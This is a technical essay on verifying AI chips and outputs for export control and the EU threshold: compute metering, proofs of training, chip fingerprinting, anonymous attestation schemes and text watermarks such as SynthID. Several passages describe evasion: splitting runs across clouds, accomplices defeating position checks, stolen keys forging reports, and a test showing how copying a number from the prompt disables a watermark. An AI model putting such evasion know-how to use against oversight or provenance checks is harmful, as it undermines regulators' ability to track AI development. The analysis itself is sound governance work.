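Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of that speed on average. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000, or about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold. If the customer had divided the work equally between two cloud companies, each would have reported about 5.2 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. To catch this, a regulator would have to recognise the same customer in both reports, so even a rule about quantities requires attributing the work to an operator.

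The method also depends on the cloud company's honesty, and it does not cover a developer that owns its chips. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a chip that meters its own work, for example by counting clock cycles, and signs the total with a key that exists only in that chip. The signature would keep the owner from editing the total afterwards and let the verifier see how much work each chip did.

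Ansari compares three designs for such a meter:

- Thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but an attacker could reach each one on the chip's surface.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which watches all data entering and leaving the chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published what it would cost in speed.
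- The performance counters that existing chips already have. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because their designers meant them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

The cheapest design also appears to conflict with confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables performance counters in full confidential mode because somebody could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A regulator would want the counters for the same reason. A purpose-built meter might avoid the conflict by releasing only a monthly total. However, Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely.

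### Cluster size and type of workload

A total from one chip is of little use if its owner can leave other chips out of the report. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so O'Gara and colleagues also discuss ways to verify which chips work together. Manufacturers could build chips into fixed groups whose members communicate quickly only with each other. Or each chip could check the cryptographic identity of every chip it connects to and stop connecting to more at a limit that a regulator can adjust.

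The adjustable limit makes unlinkability nearly impossible inside the cluster, since the chips must recognise one another. A regulator might still need only the final count, but someone has to hold the list of chips. Even a correct list might miss part of the work. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with leading ones, but they weaken the assumption that a large training run needs one large cluster.

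Confidential computing does not yet cover whole training runs either. Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described groups of up to eight Blackwell chips with encrypted connections when Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the technology could not handle more than one chip at a time. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it also covers a whole rack of the company's newer Vera Rubin chips. But a training run on 10,000 chips in groups of eight would need 1,250 groups, and a verifier would have to connect all their reports.

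A third kind of report would state whether a job is AI training. According to Ansari, classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested them against users who disguise their work.

Accuracy of 95% may also be too low to support an accusation. If a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 200 of them large training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs, it would correctly flag 190 training runs and wrongly flag 490 other jobs. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged jobs would fall outside the rule. Investigating those jobs would mean collecting more information about the customers who ran them, a loss of privacy that the accuracy figure does not measure.

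### Shavit's logged snapshots

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out the most detailed early plan for proving what a chip had trained. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. Shavit proposed that firmware occasionally take a snapshot of these weights, hash it, and keep the hash or send it to a server that the inspector trusts.

Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer for training records that explain the logged hashes. The developer would have to show that the claimed data and method produced the hashed weights. Jia and colleagues had already shown that a checker can test such a claim by repeating parts of the training. Shavit thought zero-knowledge proofs were too slow for models of this size and suggested that both sides use a neutral computer cluster for the checks.

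The scheme protects anonymity better than constant monitoring would. A hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, and inspectors would ask for an explanation only from the owners of sampled chips. Suppose 10,000 of a million chips took part in a forbidden training run. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one had taken part would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and they would not need to visit the other 999,700. The calculation assumes that every chip in the run kept a usable snapshot and that inspectors know of every chip.

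Frequent snapshots slow training, particularly if thousands of other chips have to wait for one chip to finish its snapshot, but infrequent snapshots might miss a chip's part in the run. The inspector must also be sure that the chip ran the logging firmware, which remote attestation could confirm if the reference values included that firmware.

The scheme remains a research proposal. O'Gara and colleagues listed it in 2025 among several possible methods, and Ansari concluded in 2026 that proofs of training still needed research because nobody had an efficient, provably secure protocol. Other researchers have looked for evidence outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses network traffic, and Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses electric current.

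### Identifying a chip by its physical traits

The fingerprinting method that Tee and Happel proposed for location checks doesn't need a device key. They tested it on 480 fingerprints, ten from each of 24 H200 chips for each of two starting values. They treated eight of each ten as the manufacturer's register and tried to match the other two to the right chip.

| Method | Correct matches | 95% confidence interval |
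|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The perfect score is consistent with a true error rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a single round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 wrong results. Identifying one chip among 24 also takes only about 4.6 bits of information, compared with about 20 for one among a million. A location check is easier, because the server already knows which chip should answer and only has to detect an impostor. The test is good evidence that chips of the same model differ measurably, but weak evidence that a verifier could tell all of them apart.

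The fingerprint that Alpay and Alpay take from a chip's internal delays hardly changed when an RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours. The method also distinguished this chip from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. But those are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units, so the result doesn't show that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that.

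Both methods work on rented chips. Alpay and Alpay designed theirs for customers who cannot read serial numbers or attestation reports and want to know whether the cloud company has swapped the chip. Tee and Happel adapted theirs from a 2025 paper in which Hohentanner and colleagues warned that WebGPU, a browser's interface to graphics hardware, poses a privacy risk because it can help identify devices.

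A manufacturer can revoke a chip's certificate and stop trusting its key, but nobody can revoke the chip's physical traits, and the owner can't change them without replacing the chip. If a register of fingerprints based on these traits leaked, whoever obtained it could recognise the chips for as long as the traits stayed stable, even after a sale. The owner could not prevent this by withholding a certificate, because anyone allowed to run a program on the chip can measure the traits.

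The starting value offers some protection against tracking. In a further test on eight chips, Tee and Happel found that each of 16 starting values produced clearly different fingerprints. Two observers who used different values therefore could not simply compare their records, and a verifier that kept its values secret would have something close to a private identifier. Observers who agreed on a value could still link their records. Any drift in the fingerprints over time would make them less useful for both verification and tracking.

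### When a key leaks

Attackers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from protected processors, and the owner of an AI chip has that access for years. A key can also leak before the chip is sold. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a factory that generates keys outside the devices and then copies them in must protect every copy.

A report can be false even though its signature is valid. An owner with a stolen key could sign a report that hides altered firmware or understates the amount of computation. The verifier would not detect the forgery, because the report would have the right certificate chain and the fresh random number the verifier had sent. Revoking the certificate would help only after somebody had discovered the theft.

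A former owner, a technician or an intelligence service with a copy of a chip's key could also sign a report that makes an innocent company appear to have removed a chip or run a forbidden job. Anyone who controlled the manufacturer's signing keys could even certify a chip that does not exist. The accused company could not disprove a false report by examining its signature, because a copied key produces signatures as valid as the original's.

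A report alone is therefore a sound reason to investigate, but not enough to justify a penalty. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, since no design can rule it out. Before accusing anyone, an investigator could inspect the chip and its enclosure, or compare the chip's physical fingerprint with the manufacturer's register. The fingerprint might reveal that a key was copied and clear the owner, but only if the manufacturer had already recorded an identifier that the owner can never change.

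## Proving compliance without revealing identity

A regulator checking an exported chip mainly needs to know that it is genuine and covered by a licence. Ordinary attestation establishes this by identifying the chip. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have developed ways to prove membership of a group without revealing which member is giving the proof. They designed these methods for payments and personal computers, but an AI chip could use them too. Cheating is difficult to deal with, because excluding a stolen key usually requires some way of recognising it.

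### Trusted platform modules

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip in many PCs that stores keys and can sign statements about the software the PC is running. Each TPM has a permanent key pair called the endorsement key. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) notes that, for privacy, a user may want to prove that she has a real TPM without disclosing which one. If the TPM signs everything with its endorsement key, all her transactions become linkable, so a bank and a video service that compared records could recognise the same PC.

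Manufacturers could avoid this by putting the same secret key in every TPM, so that verifiers could not tell one from another. But if an attacker extracted the key from one TPM and published it, verifiers could no longer distinguish real TPMs from software imitations.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, first chose a trusted intermediary called a Privacy CA (certification authority), which knows the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. The TPM creates a new key pair and the Privacy CA certifies it, so the verifier sees only the new key. Some phone cameras also use temporary keys to conceal their identity, with each certificate used only once.

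A Privacy CA can exclude a stolen endorsement key by removing it from the list, and it can refuse a TPM that makes suspiciously many requests. However, it takes part in every transaction, so it must always be available and as secure as an authority that normally works offline. It also knows which TPM holds each temporary key. Camenisch points out that a verifier can identify the TPM if the Privacy CA's records leak or the Privacy CA colludes with the verifier.

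Nvidia could easily play this role for AI chips, because it already certifies their permanent keys. A foreign regulator would see only temporary keys. This arrangement would do little to protect a chip's owner from the US government, which could ask Nvidia for the list linking temporary keys to permanent ones.

### Blind signatures

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed a way to keep even the issuer from recognising what it has signed. His paper *Security Without Identification* compares the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a blank slip inside and takes the envelope to the bank, which deducts a dollar from the customer's account and stamps the outside. The carbon paper copies the stamp onto the slip. When a shop later deposits the slip, the bank recognises its stamp but can't tell which of the many envelopes it stamped that day held the slip.

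The digital version replaces the envelope with multiplication by a random number. In the following toy example, all results are remainders after division by 33. The issuer has a public power, 3, and a secret power, 7, which undoes it.

1. The chip picks a random token number, 17, and a random blinding number, 2. It calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, which leaves a remainder of 4, and sends the 4 to the issuer.
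2. The issuer checks that the chip is licensed, then signs by raising 4 to its secret power. 4⁷ leaves 16, which it returns.
3. The chip divides 16 by its blinding number and gets 8, the issuer's signature on token 17.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public power. 8³ = 512, which leaves 17.

The issuer saw only 4 and 16. A chip with token 23 and blinding number 5 would also have sent a 4, so the issuer cannot connect the 4 to token 17. Every possible token has exactly one blinding number that fits, so no amount of computing power can reveal which token was signed. Enough computing power would, however, allow forgery. An attacker who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret power, so Chaum used numbers with about 200 digits. He also required valid token numbers to follow a set pattern. Without that rule, anybody could pick a signature first and calculate a token to match.

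For an export check, a chip would identify itself to the issuer with its device key, receive a signed token for the month, and later present the token to the regulator.

| Party | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Which chips collected a token, and when |
| Regulator | That a licensed chip collected this token |
| Issuer and regulator together | Both of the above, but not which chip had which token |

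Timing can still reveal a chip's identity. If only one chip collects a token one morning and a token reaches the regulator five seconds later, the match is obvious. Chaum's customers therefore hold their notes for a while before spending them, and chips could likewise wait before submitting their tokens.

The issuer cannot see the token, so it cannot check an expiry date written inside. It could instead use a different key for each month and country, as Chaum's bank uses a different signature for each denomination. *Partially Blind RSA Signatures* (Amjad, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2025) specifies a variant in which the signature also covers public information, so the month could be visible to everyone while the rest of the token stays hidden. It extends the method that *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood) describes for internet engineers.

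If someone steals a device key, the issuer can refuse to issue more tokens for that key without reducing other chips' privacy. But it can't cancel tokens the thief has already collected, because it can't recognize them. The thief can use monthly tokens until the end of the month. Shorter validity periods reduce this risk but require chips to identify themselves to the issuer more often.

A token is just a number, so its holder can copy it. The bank in Chaum's scheme keeps a list of the notes it has accepted and refuses duplicates, and expiry dates let it delete old entries. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1988) describes electronic cash that can be spent without contacting the bank at each payment. Each payment discloses part of the payer's encoded identity. One part doesn't identify the payer, but two payments with the same note almost always disclose enough to do so.

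Neither measure stops an owner from moving an unused token off the chip. The chip could collect the token in Singapore in the morning and be flown out that afternoon, and a laptop could still present the token at the end of the month.

### Group signatures

In 1991 Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures, which let any member of a group sign on its behalf. A verifier can check that some member signed but not which one. If there is a dispute, "opening" the signature reveals who signed.

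In the usual design, a group manager gives each chip a membership certificate for a secret key. To sign a message, the chip encrypts its identity so that only a tracing authority can read it. The chip then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted identity belongs to the certificate's holder and reveals nothing else. The regulator needs only one public key for the whole group, whatever its size.

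| Party | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Group manager | Which chips belong to the group |
| Regulator | That some member signed |
| Tracing authority | Who signed, for any signature it chooses to open |

*Foundations of Group Signatures* requires that if members pool their secret keys to produce a valid signature, opening it must trace it to one of them, even if they have also stolen the tracing key. Smugglers therefore could not make a signature that incriminates an honest owner's chip unless they copied that chip's own key, an attack that also works against ordinary attestation.

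Group signatures suit investigations well. If a reply arrives through a network in Hong Kong from a chip licensed only for Malaysia, the tracing authority can open the signature to identify the chip, and the group manager can revoke it. But the authority can also open every other member's signatures. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, object that it can do so at any time without the user's knowledge. Anyone who steals the tracing key can open even signatures that chips made years ago. Governments would have to decide who holds the key and whether one body should be able to use it alone.

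### Direct Anonymous Attestation

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) removed the tracing authority in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*. The Trusted Computing Group adopted their scheme (DAA) as a replacement for the Privacy CA. A TPM joins the group once, when an issuer certifies its secret key without seeing it. The TPM can then prove that it holds a certified key, and nobody, including the issuer, can trace the proof to that TPM.

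Without any tracing, a verifier could not notice a thousand fake devices sharing one stolen key. The scheme therefore has each TPM produce a pseudonym tied to a name, such as the verifier's web address. A hash function turns the name into a number ζ, and the pseudonym is

*N* = ζ^*f*,

where *f* is the TPM's secret key. Proofs under the same name have the same pseudonym, so the verifier can link them. Under different names the pseudonyms look unrelated.

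In another toy example, which uses remainders after division by 23, a TPM has the secret key 6. One verifier's name gives ζ = 2, so the TPM's pseudonym there is the remainder of 2⁶ = 64, which is 18. Another verifier's name gives ζ = 3, so the pseudonym there is the remainder of 3⁶ = 729, which is 16. Anybody could find the key here by trying all the powers, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the key or to tell that two pseudonyms came from the same one.

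The TPM also has to prove that it knows the key behind its pseudonym. Camenisch explains the basic zero-knowledge proof, due to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, which takes three messages:

1. The TPM picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, 2.
3. The TPM answers with its random number minus the challenge times the key, 5 − 2 × 6 = −7. Powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps in this arithmetic, so −7 is the same as 4.

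The verifier calculates 2⁴ × 18² = 5,184, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, matching the number the TPM sent first. The answer 4 reveals nothing about the key, because for any other key there is a random number that would also give 4. An impostor would have to guess the challenge in advance. The chance of guessing correctly is one in eleven here, but Camenisch suggests settings that lower it to one in 2⁸⁰. DAA combines this proof with a longer one showing that the issuer certified the same key.

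| Party | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Which TPMs joined |
| Verifier | That a certified TPM signed, and which proofs under one name came from the same TPM |
| Issuer and verifier together | Nothing more, if the name does not also appear elsewhere |

The choice of name therefore determines how much privacy a TPM has. If a verifier uses the same name forever, each TPM has a permanent pseudonym with that verifier. If the name changes daily, the verifier can link a TPM's proofs from the same day but not from different days. A TPM can also use a random ζ each time, which makes all its proofs unlinkable but stops the verifier from counting how many came from each TPM.

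A verifier can exclude a stolen key in two ways. If somebody publishes the key, the verifier can raise ζ to the power of the key and reject any proof with the resulting pseudonym. It can also reject a pseudonym that appears suspiciously often. Neither works against a careful thief who keeps the key secret, uses it sparingly and never uses the same name twice.

The scheme's anonymity also depends on the rest of the machine. Camenisch notes that the host computer controls the TPM's communication, so corrupted software can break anonymity by adding an identifier to each message. An AI chip's owner might install the manufacturer's monitoring software on the same server. If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reports the serial number, an anonymous proof sent over the same connection hides very little from Nvidia.

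### EPID and revocation without tracing

Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Ernie Brickell and Jiangtao Li developed at Intel, addresses the case where a thief keeps a stolen key secret. In their example, a server gives keys for decoding protected films only to genuine devices. An attacker extracts one device's EPID key, uses it to obtain a film key, and puts the film key in a piracy program. Investigators who find the program can trace the film key to the EPID signature the attacker used to get it, but they still don't know the EPID key or which device it came from.

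The revocation manager puts that signature on a list. Each signature contains a random number *B* and *B* raised to the device's secret key. From then on, every device that wants to sign has to prove, in zero knowledge, that its own key does not fit any pair on the list. An honest device can always do this, but the stolen key fails, and nobody learns which device the attacker broke into.

The proofs take time because a device needs one for every signature on the list. Brickell and Li accept this because they expect key extraction, which requires a physical attack, to be rare.

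EPID also revokes published keys, as DAA does. This is harsher, because anyone can use the published key to identify every old signature the device made. Brickell and Li describe this as an intentional penalty for a revoked device, but it falls on whoever used the device before the theft, who may have done nothing wrong.

| Scheme | How to exclude a stolen key | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy CA | Remove it from the list | The Privacy CA can always identify every device |
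| Blind signature | Stop issuing tokens to it | Devices must regularly identify themselves to the issuer |
| Group signature | Open a signature and revoke the signer | The tracing authority can identify any signer |
| DAA | Reject a published key or an overused pseudonym | Past proofs of a published key become traceable; proofs under one name are linkable |
| EPID | Reject a published key, or list a signature made with the stolen one | Past signatures of a published key become traceable |

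EPID also lets users check whether their device has been revoked, because a device needs the current list of revoked signatures in order to sign. According to Brickell and Li, nobody, including the issuer, can trace a device that has not been revoked.

Brickell and Li say a device need not be revoked when it is stolen or changes owner, because it is still genuine. Export control, however, must also exclude genuine devices, since a smuggled chip usually has its original key intact and the regulator objects only to its location. EPID could exclude such a chip if investigators had a signature they knew the chip had made abroad. The chip could then no longer sign, but the regulator would still not know its serial number or who had sold it.

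### Deployment and retreat

Camenisch, Chen and colleagues report in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that manufacturers have implemented DAA in millions of chips and that Intel built EPID into its chipsets and processors. However, the original DAA scheme had a privacy flaw that an attacker could exploit just by listening. Smyth, Ryan and Chen found the flaw through automated analysis and proposed a fix in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*.

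Camenisch and colleagues found problems in the interface of the later TPM 2.0 standard. An attacker could misuse the interface to make the TPM raise numbers they chose to the power of its secret key. On one common type of elliptic curve, this cut the key's strength from 128 bits to 85. It also let an attacker who later took over the host computer identify the anonymous signatures the machine had already made.

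One proposed fix for a separate flaw in the standard was for the TPM to add a random number to each signature. But a TPM with a hidden defect could encode its identity in that number without the owner noticing. Camenisch and colleagues designed an interface that prevents this, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of their changes. AI chips raise the same concern, because a Chinese or Malaysian buyer who distrusts an American manufacturer has no easy way to check that a number is really random.

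Intel used EPID mainly for SGX, a trusted execution environment in its processors. Each processor had a unique signing key that belonged to an EPID group, and Intel's attestation service confirmed that a signature came from a member of a valid group. Production users needed a commercial licence for the service.

Data centres moved away from this arrangement. In 2022 Intel said its newest Xeon Scalable server processors no longer supported EPID, because customers preferred ordinary signatures that gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. Intel closed the EPID service on 2 April 2025 and recommended alternatives, including ordinary signatures.

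Intel's explanation is about control, but anonymity also mattered less in a data centre. A PC goes wherever its user goes, so recognising the PC often means recognising a person. A cloud company already knows which servers it owns and loses little if a customer's software recognises one. Under export controls, though, the verifier would be working for a government and observing the cloud company, which might then have a reason to want the anonymity that data centres gave up.

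Internet engineers have continued to work on direct anonymous attestation (DAA). In *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2021) drafted a way to add a DAA issuer to the standard roles of attester, verifier and relying party. However, Nvidia's verification service still returns a unique ID for each chip.

### Proving a location and nothing more

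An anonymous proof of membership does not show where a chip is, and a landmark server that checks location by timing a signed reply learns which chip replied. *Private proofs of when and where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, January 2026) describes how a device could prove that it is inside a permitted region without disclosing where in the region. One suggested use is proving that an AI chip is operating in a US data centre.

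The method starts from ordinary position verification. Suppose two landmarks, A and B, are 1,000 km apart, and a device claims to be on the line between them, 400 km from A. Each landmark sends half of a challenge, timed so that both halves reach that point at the same moment. The device combines them and replies immediately. The landmarks check that the replies arrive exactly when they should.

Two accomplices can defeat this check with nothing at the 400 km point. One waits 350 km from A and the other 450 km from A. Each copies the half of the challenge that passes, forwards it to the other, and answers the nearer landmark as soon as it has both halves. Each answer leaves exactly when an honest reply from 400 km would have passed that accomplice. Earlier researchers proved that colluding devices can always defeat position checks that use only ordinary data, even when those checks rely on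 computational assumptions. Quantum versions make one part of the challenge a qubit, a quantum state that nobody can copy, so an accomplice who intercepts it cannot both keep it and pass it on.

Girish and colleagues add privacy in four steps:

1. The device picks a secret encryption key and sends the landmarks a commitment to it, a kind of sealed envelope that fixes the key without showing it.
2. The landmarks send a separate challenge to every point on an agreed list, covering all the places and times where the device might be.
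3. The device answers the challenge that reaches its real position, but encrypts the answer. For every other point it sends an encrypted dummy, timed to arrive when a device at that point would have replied.
4. The device then proves in zero knowledge that the sealed key turns one of the encrypted messages into a correct answer, and that this message belongs to a point inside the permitted region.

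The dummies work because they contain no answer. Suppose the device is 400 km from A and has to imitate one 700 km from A, using signals that travel at 300 km per millisecond. The imaginary device would be 300 km from B, so its reply would reach B 1 ms after the challenge. The real device is 600 km from B and its signals take 2 ms, so it sends the dummy 1 ms before the challenge arrives. It could not send a true answer that early, because it would not yet have the question. The landmarks cannot read either message, and both arrive on time.

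The same commitment can also keep a private record of a chip's past positions. The chip could commit to its position every day, and its owner could reveal the entry for one date if investigators asked about it. The owner could also prove a statement about the past, for example that the chip was not in a particular place at noon yesterday, without revealing the rest of the record.

The scheme is a long way from working in a data centre. Girish and colleagues assume perfectly synchronised clocks, instant calculation, and signals that travel in straight lines at the speed of light, whereas a real chip answers through a server and a fibre network. In an ordinary timing check, one millisecond spent calculating a reply is equivalent to 150 km of distance. The general version also runs one test for every possible position at once, although the paper sketches a less demanding version for challenges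 made only of ordinary data.

Security against colluders depends on how much quantum entanglement they share. Entanglement is a link between particles that could help distant accomplices coordinate their answers. An exponentially large amount defeats any such scheme, and existing proofs cover only attackers with limited amounts. Adding privacy halves the amount the scheme can be shown to withstand. A version without quantum equipment works only against a cheater acting alone, such as a smuggler who has shipped the chip abroad and has no accomplices near the landmarks.

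A successful proof shows only that at least one member of a group of cooperating devices was in the region. This is a serious gap for export control, because the proof still succeeds if an owner ships the licensed chip away and leaves behind a helper that holds its secrets. Girish and colleagues suggest tying the proof to a quantum object that nobody can copy, but say that even defining such a guarantee is difficult.

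The privacy guarantee holds only if the landmarks follow the rules. A dishonest operator could send challenges towards only one city and would learn that the device is there if the proof succeeded. A regulator that runs its own landmarks might be tempted to do this. Girish and colleagues call it a "poke-around-in-the-dark" attack and show that no scheme that relies on challenges aimed in one direction can prevent it. They conjecture that a version in which landmarks only broadcast could be safe.

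### Ten thousand licensed chips

Suppose a country's licences cover 10,000 chips, each chip has to send a proof every month, and smugglers have taken one. That chip cannot give a valid reply, either because it is switched off or because replies also have to pass a timing check.

With plain attestation, the regulator receives 9,999 signed reports, compares them with the list of licensed chips to find the missing serial number, and can call the owner the same day. It also builds up almost 120,000 linkable records a year, twelve for each working chip.

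With a group signature, an owner who is one chip short can have another chip sign twice, and the regulator may not notice because it will still count 10,000 valid signatures. Only the tracing authority could discover the duplicate, and a small sample would probably miss it, because the sample would have to include both of the chip's signatures. If the authority opened 1,000 signatures at random, it would have a 1% chance of finding the pair. Opening 5,000 would raise the chance to 25%. To be certain, it would have to open all 10,000, and then it would learn as much as it would from plain attestation.

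*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that its holder can present a fixed number of times for each purpose. The server that checks the presentations cannot link them to each other or to when it issued the credential. Each presentation carries a tag calculated from the holder's secret, the purpose and a counter. A holder that goes over the limit has to reuse a counter value, so the server sees the same tag twice.

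The regulator would check each chip's device key, issue the chip one credential, and then set the purpose to "March 2027" and the limit to one. A chip that answered twice in March would produce two identical tags, so the regulator can count the different tags to learn how many chips answered. If it counts 9,999, one of the 10,000 chips has not answered. That could be any of them, so the regulator would need another 13.3 bits of information to identify it.

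| | Plain attestation | Group signature | Rate-limited token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one chip secretly answer for another? | No | Yes, unless the authority opens both signatures | No |
| Can the regulator detect one missing chip? | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Can it tell which chip is missing? | Yes | Only if the authority opens all the signatures | No |
| Can it recognise a chip the next month? | Yes | No | No |
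| Who can identify a chip from an old record? | Anyone with the list of chips | The tracing authority | Nobody |

DAA would give the same count if the regulator used the month as the name. It would also let other people check the proofs. With the rate-limited credential, checking a proof requires the issuer's private key, so the regulator would have to issue the credentials itself or share a key with whoever does.

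Because the token is anonymous, the regulator can't tell whether a repeated shortfall comes from the same chip. If it sees 9,999 tags from 10,000 chips in both March and April, the same chip may have been missing both times, or one may have been in repair in March and another in April. Breakdowns make this worse, because at the failure rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 45 of the 10,000 chips would fail each year, or nearly four a month. Owners would have to report these failures, and inspectors would need to see the broken chips, since an owner could report a smuggled chip as broken. Only the chips reported as broken would lose their anonymity.

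The regulator could narrow the search by giving each company its own set of credentials. If the missing chip belongs to a company with 500 chips, inspectors would have to count only those instead of all 10,000. Companies would lose little privacy, since the licences already show how many chips each one bought. However, the regulator could learn something about a company's activities, because a monthly count for each company would show when part of its fleet goes offline.

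Two practical problems remain. First, the regulator still sees the network address each token comes from. Chips could send their tokens through a relay to hide it, but not for a timing check, because the relay adds delay. Second, the regulator cannot revoke an individual chip's credential. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on how automated programs could log in to websites anonymously, states that controls that depend on identifying the abuser are incompatible with anonymous authentication. The simplest workaround is to replace all the credentials every few months and leave out the chips that the regulator no longer trusts.

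The token is not a finished standard that regulators could adopt today. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group took up the proposal in October 2025 on condition that a panel of cryptographers approved it, according to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The draft by Yun and colleagues expired in September 2026, and the IETF now lists it as a dead document.

A regulator could also combine the methods, collecting anonymous tokens every month and asking for identified attestations only when the count falls short without explanation. Most chips would then leave no linkable records in an ordinary month. How often the regulator asked for identified attestations would depend largely on how promptly owners reported broken chips. With four failures a month, a few late reports could trigger an identified check of all 10,000 chips each time.

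## Marks and signatures in AI outputs

Someone who wants to know whether an AI system produced a text or a picture usually has only the file. They cannot send a random number to the chip that ran the model, so the evidence has to come with the output. A watermark is part of the words or pixels, while provenance metadata is a signed record attached to the file. Either could name the user but doesn't have to.

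### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Several tokens are often about equally good, so the software can leave a pattern in its choices without the reader noticing.

Later work on detection mostly starts from the test that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. Their method adds three steps before each choice:

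1. The software puts the previous token through a secret hash function and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed fraction γ of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens and then picks as usual.

The lists change with every word, so no word is always green. A detector that has the secret can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. Suppose a text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green. A writer who doesn't know the lists will use about γ*T* green tokens by chance, and the test measures how far the text exceeds that number:

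*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, chance alone would produce about 50 green tokens. If the text has 90, then *z* = (90 − 50) / √37.5 ≈ 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. A 200-token text needs 75 green tokens to reach it.

The formula treats the count as if it followed a bell curve, which is only approximately true. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the test therefore gives more false positives than it should. In this example, direct calculation shows that an unmarked text reaches 75 green tokens about 6 times in 100,000, twice the expected rate. It reaches 90 about 6.5 times in 10 billion, some twenty times the formula's figure. These errors hardly matter for one text and one key, but they do matter when a detector tests many keys.

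Repetition can also distort the test. If a phrase happens to contain a green token, a human writer who uses it thirty times collects thirty green tokens, so a well-designed detector counts each phrase only once. The method is weakest where the next word is nearly certain. "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", and a small bonus for other words won't change that. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, on news-style passages of 200 tokens, the detector found 98.4% of marked texts. The texts it missed were typically passages the model had memorised.

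### SynthID and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for several media. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports that Google had used the image version on more than ten billion images and video frames. Google DeepMind published the text version in *Nature* in 2024, and its competitor Anthropic adopted a variant for its Claude models in August 2026.

SynthID-Text replaces the random number that would otherwise decide each word with a tournament between candidate words. The results depend on a secret key and the few words before. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi and sees all the moves can tell that they came from it. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no significant difference.

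Anthropic adopted the mark to comply with EU law but applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. It is also adding the mark to older models, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Opus 3 among them. Some older models may not carry the mark reliably if a user changes the settings that control randomness.

A detected mark shows that Claude probably chose many of the words, but not that Claude was the author. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will be marked because Claude chose every English word. An essay in which Claude corrected only the spelling probably will not be marked. Anthropic warns that a mark is not conclusive and that its absence doesn't prove a human wrote the text.

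### Tests of detection, removal and forgery

Outsiders without the key find it hard to tell whether a mark is present. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked. The test asks the model to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark should tilt the choice in a consistent direction after a given number, whatever came earlier in the sentence. Ten versions of the test found no watermark, although the same test detected SynthID-Text on a small open model.

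SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the few words before it have already appeared. Desyatirikov showed on the open model that if the software also counts words in the prompt, copying a number from the prompt turns off the mark where the test checks for it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

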